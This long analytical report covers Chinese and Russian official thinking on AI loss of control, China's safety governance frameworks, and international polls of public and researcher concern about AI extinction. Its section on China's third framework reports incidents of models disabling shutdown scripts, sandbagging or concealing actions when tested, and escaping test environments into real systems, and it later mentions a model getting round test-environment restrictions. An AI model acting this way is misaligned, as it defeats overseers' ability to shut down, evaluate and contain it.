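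Some senior officials write about AI *anquan* with quite different dangers in mind. On 13 September 2026, the day before the framework came out, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six risks of AI, none of which was loss of control. The summary by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), begins with hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours. Such use could endanger "political, institutional and ideological security", in the English wording of Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). The other five risks were cyberattacks, espionage, foreign technological monopolies, strains on social governance, and changes in warfare.

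### From a remote possibility to reported incidents

China's first official loss-of-control scenario appeared in the first version of the safety framework in September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control.

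China's diplomatic texts are less specific. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Foreign Ministry supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. In the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, it called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". MIRI quotes both passages as encouraging signs, but they concern who should make the rules rather than what might go wrong.

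The second version of the framework, from September 2025, contains a more dramatic scenario, in which AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then seeks power. It also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

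*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters also feared that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that this version had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

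These remedies are weak compared with the danger described. A switch would do little to stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere, which the drafters feared might happen.

The third version was released at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. In it, the committee describes some loss of control as having already happened. It cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

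- Models refused to shut down, and changed or disabled the script that would have stopped them.
- Models recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done.
- Models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems, to get better scores.

The last description fits the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face two months earlier. The committee also writes that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that whether people can foresee and control the result "demands attention and vigilance". It wants timely action against risks that endanger human survival and development, and research into norms that countries could agree on for catastrophic risks. In the paragraph on those norms, it also describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

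### What binds companies and what does not

Most of these texts create no legal duty. The table sorts the main ones by their force.

| Text | Force | What it contains on control |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, 2021 to 2023 | Binding | Mainly control of content |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Statement of intent | Support for UN talks on an international institution |
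| Commitments by 17 companies | Voluntary promise | A Chinese version of the Seoul safety commitments |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Statement of intent | A call for a widely recognised safety framework |
| Safety framework 2.0, September 2025 | Guidance | AI that seeks power after a leap in intelligence; emergency stops |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidelines | "Operational loss of control"; users keep the final decision |
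| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Political signal | "Forestall loss of control" |
| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Shutdown refusal, deception, self-improvement |

Guidance can quickly become rules in China. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after the second framework, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Some of the standards were in effect by October 2025. The ones that Sheehan and Singer mention require labels on AI-generated content, so the first part of the framework to take effect was unrelated to AI escaping human control.

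In May 2026, the cyberspace regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These come closer to an everyday rule about control, requiring developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. "Loss of control" here is operational and would presumably include an agent deleting the wrong files.

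The 17 companies made their commitments through an industry alliance that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent all took part, although nobody from these three had signed the first four IDAIS statements. This could mean the worry has spread from professors to companies, but Chinese companies also have good commercial reasons to make promises that the ministry favours. The commitments have gained some recognition abroad, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions both them and the second framework (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*).

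China has no general AI law. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that work on broader legislation was speeding up. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

### Shanghai, July 2026

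Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. According to the official transcript, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". He also said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

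Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, writes in the DigiChina collection that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to the Party's political control, to cybersecurity, or to a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems that go wrong, but she is not sure that China's leaders worry about misalignment as AI safety researchers elsewhere understand it. The day before, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had used human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power.

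Most of the speech is about growth and cooperation. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years. Straight after the sentence about human control, he objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions.

Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the host's summary, which the participating countries did not have to sign. The first three of its fifteen points are about innovation, spreading AI through the economy, and open source. Human control comes seventh. In the eighth point, the chair asks "global leading AI enterprises" to do their research "with prudence". Most of the leading companies were American, so this request placed little burden on China. The words "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" appear in neither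 the statement nor Xi's speech.

At the same conference, countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. It is supposed to help developing countries catch up in AI. Its founding principles include respect for sovereignty and equality between countries. The chair's statement gives it no role in inspecting dangerous systems.

### Warnings at home, and few open sceptics

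Andrew Yao has been much blunter than his government. At the 2024 conference in Shanghai, he said people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He thought this could result from the nature of the machines or from malicious people. In June 2025, he warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and he called for attention to existential risks.

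Yi Zeng repeated his comparison between people and ants in a March 2024 interview, adding that many people expect a superintelligence to compete with humans for resources. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe.

Few prominent Chinese researchers or executives seem to openly dismiss the risk of extinction the way Yann LeCun and Michael I. Jordan do. This doesn't mean that the rest agree with Yao. A Chinese scientist who finds the fear absurd has little reason to attack it, because nobody in power in Beijing proposes to stop research over it. Some may also avoid contradicting Yao, or a phrase that Xi has used, to protect their careers.

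There is more disagreement about remedies. Fu Ying, who supports the safety institute, has publicly rejected Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Her position also suits Chinese developers of open models.

Officials seem calmer than Yao. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government warned of threats to China's stability while dismissing American calls for a slowdown. The state newspaper *Global Times* called Anthropic's appeal to slow down a "Cold War" tactic. The refusal alone does not show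 that the government is unconcerned, because a government can fear losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down for a rival.

### Sincere, or useful?

MIRI reads the Chinese signals as a willingness to cooperate. Its memo, updated in October 2026, collects statements by Xi, two other top Party leaders, diplomats and scientists. MIRI has a reason to be hopeful, since its campaign needs China to be a possible partner. The memo quotes Xi on human control but leaves out his next sentence, which is about national security.

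Sheehan and Singer offer better evidence of sincerity. They conclude that the second framework was written mainly for a Chinese audience, and a text for Chinese officials and companies is more likely to contain what its drafters think than one for foreigners, which might be mere diplomacy. The regulator launched the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later, and standards bodies began using it almost at once. There is also evidence of a foreign audience, since TC260 published an official English translation and the announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) links the framework to the Foreign Ministry's 2023 initiative.

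They also suggest a motive that requires no special concern for humanity. A powerful AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too, and a government that tries to supervise every large organisation in the country has an obvious reason to dislike that.

Other observers emphasise what China gains from talking about safety. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes "open source" and "inclusive AI" as Beijing's argument for its own vision of global governance. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, sees the new Shanghai organisation as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries to Chinese technology. Lu leaves open whether the new attention to safety is strategic or opportunistic. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed CnAISDA mostly because it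 wanted a place in global discussions, even though its scientists seem genuinely worried.

Export controls on chips also make China's statements about AI safety harder to interpret. China's delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks put the controls first, Xi alluded to them in Shanghai, and TC260 lists them as a safety risk. A government that wanted chips would find it useful to present the restrictions as an obstacle to safety. That motive would explain why the controls keep appearing next to human control of AI, but not why technical committees write about disabled shutdown scripts, since doing so doesn't help China get chips.

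The two sides of the dispute are partly talking about different people. The case that the concern is sincere is strong for Yao and Zeng, who have held the same position for years. It is fairly good for the experts who draft the frameworks, although loss of control is only one of nearly thirty risks in the second version. It is much weaker for the top leadership, whose few statements are as consistent with ambition as with worry. Most of the official texts also describe loss of control without saying that it could kill everyone.

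### What conduct would show

Speeches cost a government very little. Better evidence would be conduct that costs money or delays products and brings no diplomatic reward.

Spending on safety research is the simplest measure, but nobody seems to have published a total for China in 2026. The signers of several IDAIS statements asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, and there is no sign that Beijing or any Chinese company has adopted that target. Published research is a partial substitute for spending figures. Singer and colleagues report a noticeable increase in Chinese technical work on safety by 2023, including detailed surveys of alignment methods. Chinese scientists also built SALAD-Bench, which tests whether models will help with weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. These publications show that Chinese researchers are working on safety, but they don't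 show that the government is paying much for it.

More is known about tests of models, which several members of CnAISDA run. Some tests check for catastrophic abilities, such as advising users on how to make dangerous chemicals, and others for answers that might harm China's image. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear, and in October 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that China was behind the United States in evaluating the most advanced risks. One of the most striking results for a Chinese model in 2026 came from the UK's AI Security Institute. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got round the restrictions of a test environment there. If Chinese institutes regularly published reports of this kind, including bad results for Chinese companies, that would be good evidence of concern, because the reports would embarrass companies that the government wants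 to promote.

Of the ways a developer could show concern, delaying a release would sacrifice the most, but there is no well-known case of a Chinese developer holding back a model for fear of losing control of it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference at which Xi spoke about loss of control. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

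Media reports in mid-2026 suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models. Arcesati warns that the motive could be fear of leaking technology rather than fear of what the models might do. If Chinese companies still sold the restricted models at home, the reason would probably be commercial or strategic. Withholding them from Chinese customers too would suggest that someone in Beijing was afraid of the models themselves.

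## 2023 to 2026: what surveys of publics, students and researchers found

Since 2023, pollsters have asked more than 150,000 people in dozens of countries about AI. Most of the questions measure general worry, which can come from lost jobs, faked videos or surveillance as easily as from fear of extinction. The few international polls that mention extinction left out China. None of the main international surveys covered Russia, and no widely cited Russian poll seems to have included a question about extinction.

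### General worry about AI

Four recent surveys are large enough to compare many countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes a survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American organisation. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, gives results from the polling company Ipsos. *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (GlobeScan, May 2026) compares members of Generation Z, people born roughly from the late 1990s to the early 2010s. GZERO Media (2026) summarises a poll by Public First, a British research firm.

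| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | What people judged | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | January to June 2025 | 25 countries, about 33,000 adults | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | No | No |
| Ipsos | March and April 2025 | 30 countries, 23,216 adults | Whether AI products make them nervous or excited, and whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks | Yes | No |
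| GlobeScan | July and August 2025 | 33 markets, 31,960 people of all ages | How serious a global problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" are | Yes | No |
| Public First | Published June 2026 | 15 countries, over 18,000 people | What worries them most about the next five years | No | No |

Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy (both 50%) and lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%).

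The Indian figure is weak evidence of calm, because many of the people Pew interviewed there were probably unfamiliar with AI. About a quarter chose none of the three answers, and fewer than half had heard even a little about the technology.

Ipsos found that 59% of people across the countries it surveyed saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, while 52% said the products made them nervous, so at least a tenth must have given both answers. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in either country were nervous. The Chinese result is harder to check than the others because Ipsos supplied it to Stanford separately and may not have included it in its own reports.

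GlobeScan's results show the sharpest contrast between China and the United States. Among Generation Z, 40% of Americans and 40% of Indians called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with 13% of Chinese. GlobeScan links the American answers mainly to jobs and economic prospects. A young American who expects a chatbot to take entry-level jobs would count as worried here, so the 27-point gap is weak evidence of a difference in concern about extinction.

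Just over a third of respondents to Public First's survey put the development of AI among their main worries for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Loss of human control was one of the most common fears, along with unemployment and misuse, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". This is good evidence that the idea has spread well beyond researchers. The national differences, though, concern the broader question of whether AI will make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, while Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

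Some of this worry is about governments rather than the technology itself. Pew found that people who are enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In India 89% trusted their country to do so, compared with 44% in the United States. So an American and an Indian who expect the same technology might answer a pollster differently because only one of them trusts the authorities to handle it well.

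### The extinction statement put to the public

Three weeks before the Bletchley summit, the British government paid the polling company Deltapoll to test the extinction statement's wording on the public. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online between 9 and 13 October 2023 in each of nine countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

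The share of respondents who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. No more than 13% disagreed in any country. In nearly every country, more than half were also worried about humans losing control of AI.

South Korea came first in this poll and last for general worry in Pew's. South Koreans also told Deltapoll that AI had more benefits than risks. A person can like a technology and still want governments to guard against the worst it could do. A ranking of countries by general worry therefore can't substitute for a ranking by concern about extinction, and most of the world has been ranked only by general worry.

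People can also agree with the statement without thinking extinction likely, as some of its signers did, or reject it without dismissing the danger. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the American research organisation Rethink Priorities, followed up a June 2023 poll in which 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common objection, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other things mattered more, particularly climate change.

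That 26% is at least twice the share of Americans who disagreed in Deltapoll's survey four months later. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. The two pollsters probably offered different answer options, and a "neither agree nor disagree" option will attract many people who would otherwise disagree. In Britain, Public First found that 48% agreed and 12% disagreed, similar to Deltapoll's results.

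### Rating AI alone or against other dangers

A larger difference appears when people have to compare AI with other threats. In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries to choose up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. In each country, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI, and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. English, Posthofen and colleagues, who work for YouGov, report averages of 61% for nuclear war, 40% for climate change, 30% for a pandemic, 14% for the bees dying out and 13% for AI. They conclude that the public seems unlikely to consider AI an existential threat.

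The American results show that the conclusion goes too far. The table compares four ways of asking. The first and third results come from earlier polls that Corvino and Li (2024) cite in *Survey*, their study of Chinese students.

| What pollsters asked | When | American result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely AI is to cause extinction | 2023 | 17% "very likely", 27% "somewhat likely" |
| Whether reducing the risk should be a global priority | June 2023 | 59% agreed |
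| Which of several dangers is the likeliest cause of extinction | Spring 2023 | AI came last |
| Up to three likely causes, from a list | August 2025 | Between 9% and 16% chose AI |

Ranking questions measure the order of people's fears, not their size. Suppose a woman in Ohio thinks there is a 20% chance that nuclear war will end humanity, a 15% chance that climate change will, a 12% chance that a pandemic will and a 10% chance that AI will. She is more alarmed about AI than most researchers are, yet she would rank it last and leave it out of her three choices. Reporting the first two rows as evidence that Americans are frightened of AI, or the last two as evidence that they are not, would misread the numbers.

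Asking people to rate a danger on its own, on the other hand, can overstate their concern. They may never have considered the danger before the pollster raised it, and it is easy to call it "somewhat likely" or to agree that something so terrible should be a priority.

Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain, between 31 July and 2 August 2024, to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause extinction in the next hundred years. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. Because the open question didn't suggest an answer, 9% seems a fairer estimate of settled concern than the 48% who agreed with a prewritten statement, though it misses people who would have put AI fourth.

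Chinese respondents can also appear worried or calm about AI, depending on the question. Corvino and Li report that in 2022 Ipsos found 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, the highest share of any country in the poll, compared with 35% of Americans. The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reports on another Ipsos question, about what people expected to happen in 2023. On average across 34 countries, 27% thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year, and the figures for China, India and Indonesia were well above that average.

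The same company found the Chinese public to be both the most hopeful about AI and among the most likely to expect trouble from it. People can enjoy AI products and still expect one somewhere to go wrong. "Rogue" is also vague enough to cover a computer virus, so neither result is good evidence of whether people fear extinction. Both polls were taken before ChatGPT had been in wide use for long, and they are now useful mainly as a warning about method.

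### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

The most detailed published survey of Chinese views on extinction is by Corvino and Li. The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, published it in August 2024. From 18 to 20 April that year, they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited participants through "Treehole" forums, which only current students can enter, and paid each one 3 to 20 yuan (up to about $2.80). To keep out bots and repeat respondents, they checked IP addresses and paid participants through accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging service.

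| Statement or proposal | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% | 12% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 26% | 61% | 14% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 19% |
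| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Asked about AI's effects on their own daily lives, 31% were worried and 49% were worried only somewhat or not at all.

The students, who were among China's best-educated young people, also ranked possible causes of human extinction. They ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had given it a similar ranking the year before.

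The same thousand students, who put AI at the bottom of a list of things that might end humanity, look more concerned in another of the survey's rankings. When they chose the most worrying of the risks that AI poses, surveillance and loss of privacy got the most first-choice votes, 27%, and existential risk came second. Existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation, when lower choices were also counted.

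Corvino and Li conclude that elite Chinese students are less worried about extinction than people in the United States and Europe. Their results on a pause support this fairly well, since 35% of the students were in favour, compared with 51% to 61% of Americans in earlier polls. Their results on extinction are weaker evidence. Students were asked how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", but the published figures show how many agreed that it could. Corvino and Li compare these figures with an American poll on how likely people thought extinction was. The comparison is also between students and adults of all ages, so it cannot show how much of the difference between 17% and 44% comes from nationality.

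Sixty-one percent of the students rejected the claim that AI would be safe without cooperation between China and the United States. Most of them probably thought cooperation was necessary, but a student who expected AI to be dangerous even with cooperation would have given the same answer.

Students at Tsinghua reported knowing more about AI than students at Peking University did, and were less likely to believe it would surpass human intelligence. Knowing more about AI evidently doesn't lead everyone to share the fears of Andrew Yao, who teaches at Tsinghua.

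These results don't describe the Chinese public, but they matter because graduates of these two universities will run many of the country's laboratories and ministries. The responses date from April 2024, before any of the incidents that China's standards committee now cites as loss of control, and more than two years before President Xi used that phrase.

### Samples and translation

Survey results can differ between countries because of how pollsters find respondents. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview from the British research centre GovAI, warns that results depend heavily on how the question is framed, how people are sampled and when the survey is run.

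India's results differ most clearly between surveys. It was the second least worried of 25 countries in Pew's survey and joint most worried of 33 in GlobeScan's, conducted only a few months apart. Pew interviewed Indians of all ages in person, including people who are rarely or never online. GlobeScan's survey was online, and its figures are for young people. Young Indians with internet access are more likely to have read about AI and to be competing for the jobs it may change. The questions also differed, so we can't tell from these two results how much each difference contributed to the gap.

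The reverse happened in Italy. Half of Italian adults told Pew, by telephone, that they were more concerned than excited about AI, while only 13% of young Italians told GlobeScan that its dangers were very serious. Age may explain part of the difference, since older people were more likely to be mainly concerned in 18 of Pew's 25 countries.

Online samples cause the most trouble in poorer countries. Researchers at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online, and Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The Melbourne team replies that the differences between countries remain after adjusting for age and education. That is partly reassuring, but no adjustment can recover the opinions of villagers the survey never reached. In the same study, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key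 findings on public attitudes towards AI* that about half of the respondents felt they didn't understand AI, or when and how people use it. When people don't understand a subject, their answers can change easily with the wording of the question.

Small samples can also mislead. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) asked people in Germany and China to score statements about AI for risk. Every Chinese participant who scored misuse by criminals gave it the maximum, 100, while AI surpassing human intelligence scored 40. Such perfect agreement would be almost impossible in a large group, so only a few people can have rated each statement, and the gap is weak evidence that Chinese people fear misuse far more than superintelligence. The German participants gave a score of 83 to the risk that AI would increase social justice, which suggests that some of them understood the task differently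 from the researchers. The scores measure how risky participants rated each statement, so a 40 doesn't mean that 40% of them were afraid.

Translation adds uncertainty. Corvino and Li couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally into Chinese, so they used "frontier AI", a more common phrase with a similar meaning. Answers to a question about AI *anquan* would be even harder to compare, because one respondent might think of runaway machines and another of hackers or political rumours. Even with a perfect translation, respondents in some countries tend to avoid extreme answers, which would lower the share who call anything "very serious". Japan had one of the lowest figures in GlobeScan's survey and the weakest support for independent safety tests in Deltapoll's, and a habit of cautious answering would explain both.

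### Answering under censorship

People in China may hesitate to tell a pollster what they think. The students' answers were anonymous, but they had to submit a WeChat identity to be paid, and some might have wondered who would see it. Corvino and Li admit that they had little control over this. They single out the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States as political, and the students strongly supported their government's position on both.

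However, the students' answers on surveillance suggest that many felt free to answer on at least some sensitive points. More students chose surveillance as AI's most worrying risk than chose anything else, in a country that has covered its cities with cameras. A student anxious to please the authorities would have been unlikely to choose it, though the students may have been thinking of companies rather than the police.

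International results also weaken the case for attributing China's low figure to censorship. In GlobeScan's survey, China's 13% matched Italy's and was slightly above Japan's 12%. People in Italy and Japan can speak freely about AI, so fear of speaking openly isn't needed to explain a low figure. Censorship can still affect opinion by limiting what people read. If a government controls the news and promotes AI as the future of the economy, its public will probably be more optimistic about AI, even if everyone answers honestly.

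It is also hard to know which answer on extinction Chinese respondents would consider safe. In April 2024 China's leadership had expressed no clear view. Since Xi's speech in July 2026, a cautious person might think it wise to sound both concerned about loss of control and enthusiastic about AI. A future rise in Chinese concern could therefore partly reflect official language. Pollsters in Russia would face similar difficulties.

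### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published AI research. Participants who were asked specifically about extinction received one of three questions. The first was how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second was how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to lead to the same outcome. The third was the first question limited to the next hundred years.

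The first version of the question was answered by 1,321 people. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, their median answer was the often-quoted 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question covers both extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them, so neither figure is for extinction alone.

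Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. Only about 14% of those invited took part. The true median for the profession is lower than the survey's 5% if sceptics like Dietterich were more likely to refuse, but not if researchers of every opinion were equally likely to ignore the invitation.

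Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly adapted version of the question, and the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The change in the question and the gap of more than two years may account for some of the difference, but the audience was also not a random sample, because its members had chosen to attend an event on AI risk.

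A British survey that approached the subject differently found much less alarm. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of researchers had that concern, in universities and companies alike. They were far more interested in who was using today's systems and what harm might follow. A larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. The 3% is a share of researchers, not a probability like the 5%, so a researcher who sees a 5% chance of disaster may still worry more from day to day about biased software.

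Researchers can also take the risk seriously while being more hopeful about AI than the public. The AI Index cites Pew surveys from 2024 of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States and 5,410 American adults. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 23% of the public. This 50-point gap within one country is a reason not to compare Chinese scientists with American voters.

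### Researchers in China

No large survey of researchers in China seems to have asked for a probability of extinction. The 2023 survey probably included some of these researchers, since it recruited people through their publications, but its headline figures combine all countries.

The nearest substitute is a 2023 survey by one of Yi Zeng's centres, which Corvino and Li describe. It asked young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields in China about "strong AI", a term that covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. About 76% thought it could be achieved, though most did not expect it before 2050. These answers rule out the idea that China is calm because its researchers think such machines are impossible, but are consistent with the danger seeming too distant to matter. AI has advanced so fast since then that respondents' estimates may have changed a good deal.

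*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with leading researchers about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. Those who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread scepticism. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Several interviewees described similar scepticism among colleagues in Germany and Britain, and contrasted them with Silicon Valley.

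The interviewers call the international comparison speculative because they had little data. If it is right, the main divide is between a few American companies and the people near them on one side and everyone else on the other, rather than between China and the West.

Exposure to the arguments may explain some of this. In Field's 2025 survey of AI experts, those who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Researchers in Beijing or Berlin who have never come across those ideas might worry more if they did. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, so the link doesn't prove that reading causes worry. Some experts also know the arguments well and reject them.

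Researchers can also doubt an intelligence explosion and still worry about extinction. Yi Zeng wrote in 2023 that unintelligent machines were the more urgent threat to human survival. A survey that asked Chinese researchers only about runaway self-improvement would count someone with his view as a sceptic.

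## 2025 to 2026: Russia, India, the United Nations and other governments

There are no polls on extinction from Russia, so most of the evidence comes from its officials and companies. They talk far more about falling behind in AI than about losing control of it. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America are also more concerned with falling behind, but in late 2026 some of them signed texts about keeping the most advanced AI under human control.

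### Russia's "nuclear club"

The extinction statement ranks AI with nuclear war as a danger. In November 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin compared AI to nuclear weapons as a source of power. He was first deputy chief executive of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank where the Russian signer Albert Efimov had worked. Vedyakhin said that countries with their own large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were forming a new "nuclear club". In Reuters' *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*, he counts Russia among seven countries with home-grown AI. He thought the club was effectively closed, because starting now would be "extremely costly, almost impossible".

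Vedyakhin was thinking of the influence that nuclear technology gives a country, not of the destruction it can cause. A government that sees AI as a way to join a group of great powers has a reason to develop it quickly, while one that fears AI as it fears nuclear war has a reason to want limits on everyone, including itself.

He also made the practical argument that Russian organisations can't put confidential information into a foreign model, so the country needs at least two or three original models for public services, healthcare and education. This concern is reasonable but unrelated to AI escaping human control. Sberbank also has its own model to sell, GigaChat.

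President Vladimir Putin had used similar language a year earlier, at the bank's annual AI conference in Moscow. According to the President of Russia's transcript, *AI Journey international conference* (2024), he said a growing number of experts expected "strong artificial intelligence", which would surpass people in key activities, to arrive in the foreseeable future. Many people who expect this are frightened by it. Putin concluded that Russia must take part as an equal in the global race to build strong AI.

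He wanted Russia to keep its "worldview sovereignty", because the people who build AI systems put their own values, history and national interests into them. He mentioned risks once in his opening speech, when he proposed an international planning session in Russia to help people respond to them. He did not mention loss of control.

### An ethics code for civilian AI

Russian companies have a common text on the dangers of AI, a national code of ethics with 1,294 signatories. It is run by the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian technology, industrial and financial companies. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* describes the code as voluntary and non-binding. The code covers only civilian AI, so a company can sign it and still build autonomous weapons.

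At a single technology congress, 423 organisations signed the code, about a third of the total, which suggests that signing requires little of an organisation. The commission that oversees the code has working groups on medicine, education, the courts, journalism, and assessing the risks and humanitarian impact of AI, but none specifically on loss of control. The commission's chairman, Andrey Neznamov, works for Sberbank.

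Russia also uses the code for diplomacy. Western governments have kept Russia out of their AI summits since 2023, and it has built a modest international network through the code. Companies from Africa and Belarus have signed it, and an international council attached to it has members from 23 countries, more than half of them African. Russia also has a memorandum with Iran on AI ethics.

### "Controlled autonomy"

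In July 2026 Vedyakhin was in Shanghai for the conference at which President Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control. He told a Chinese news outlet that Russian companies favoured "controlled autonomy" for AI agents. According to the AI Alliance (2026), he wanted agents to build a record of reliability on routine tasks before anyone let them run critical infrastructure, because the consequences of mistakes there are too serious.

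Sberbank had already gone beyond routine tasks at the end of 2025, when it issued a loan to a corporate client with no employee involved between the application and the decision. The Russian stand in Shanghai also displayed a "self-developing" agent whose evolution visitors could watch.

Vedyakhin said that models can't yet set their own goals, and that the task was to build practical AI rather than race for AGI. That aim is more modest than Putin's ambition in 2024. But models' inability to set their own goals is weak reassurance about control. In the paperclip thought experiment, the machine does its damage by pursuing a goal that people gave it. The incidents that China's standards committee cited two months later didn't require models to have their own goals either.

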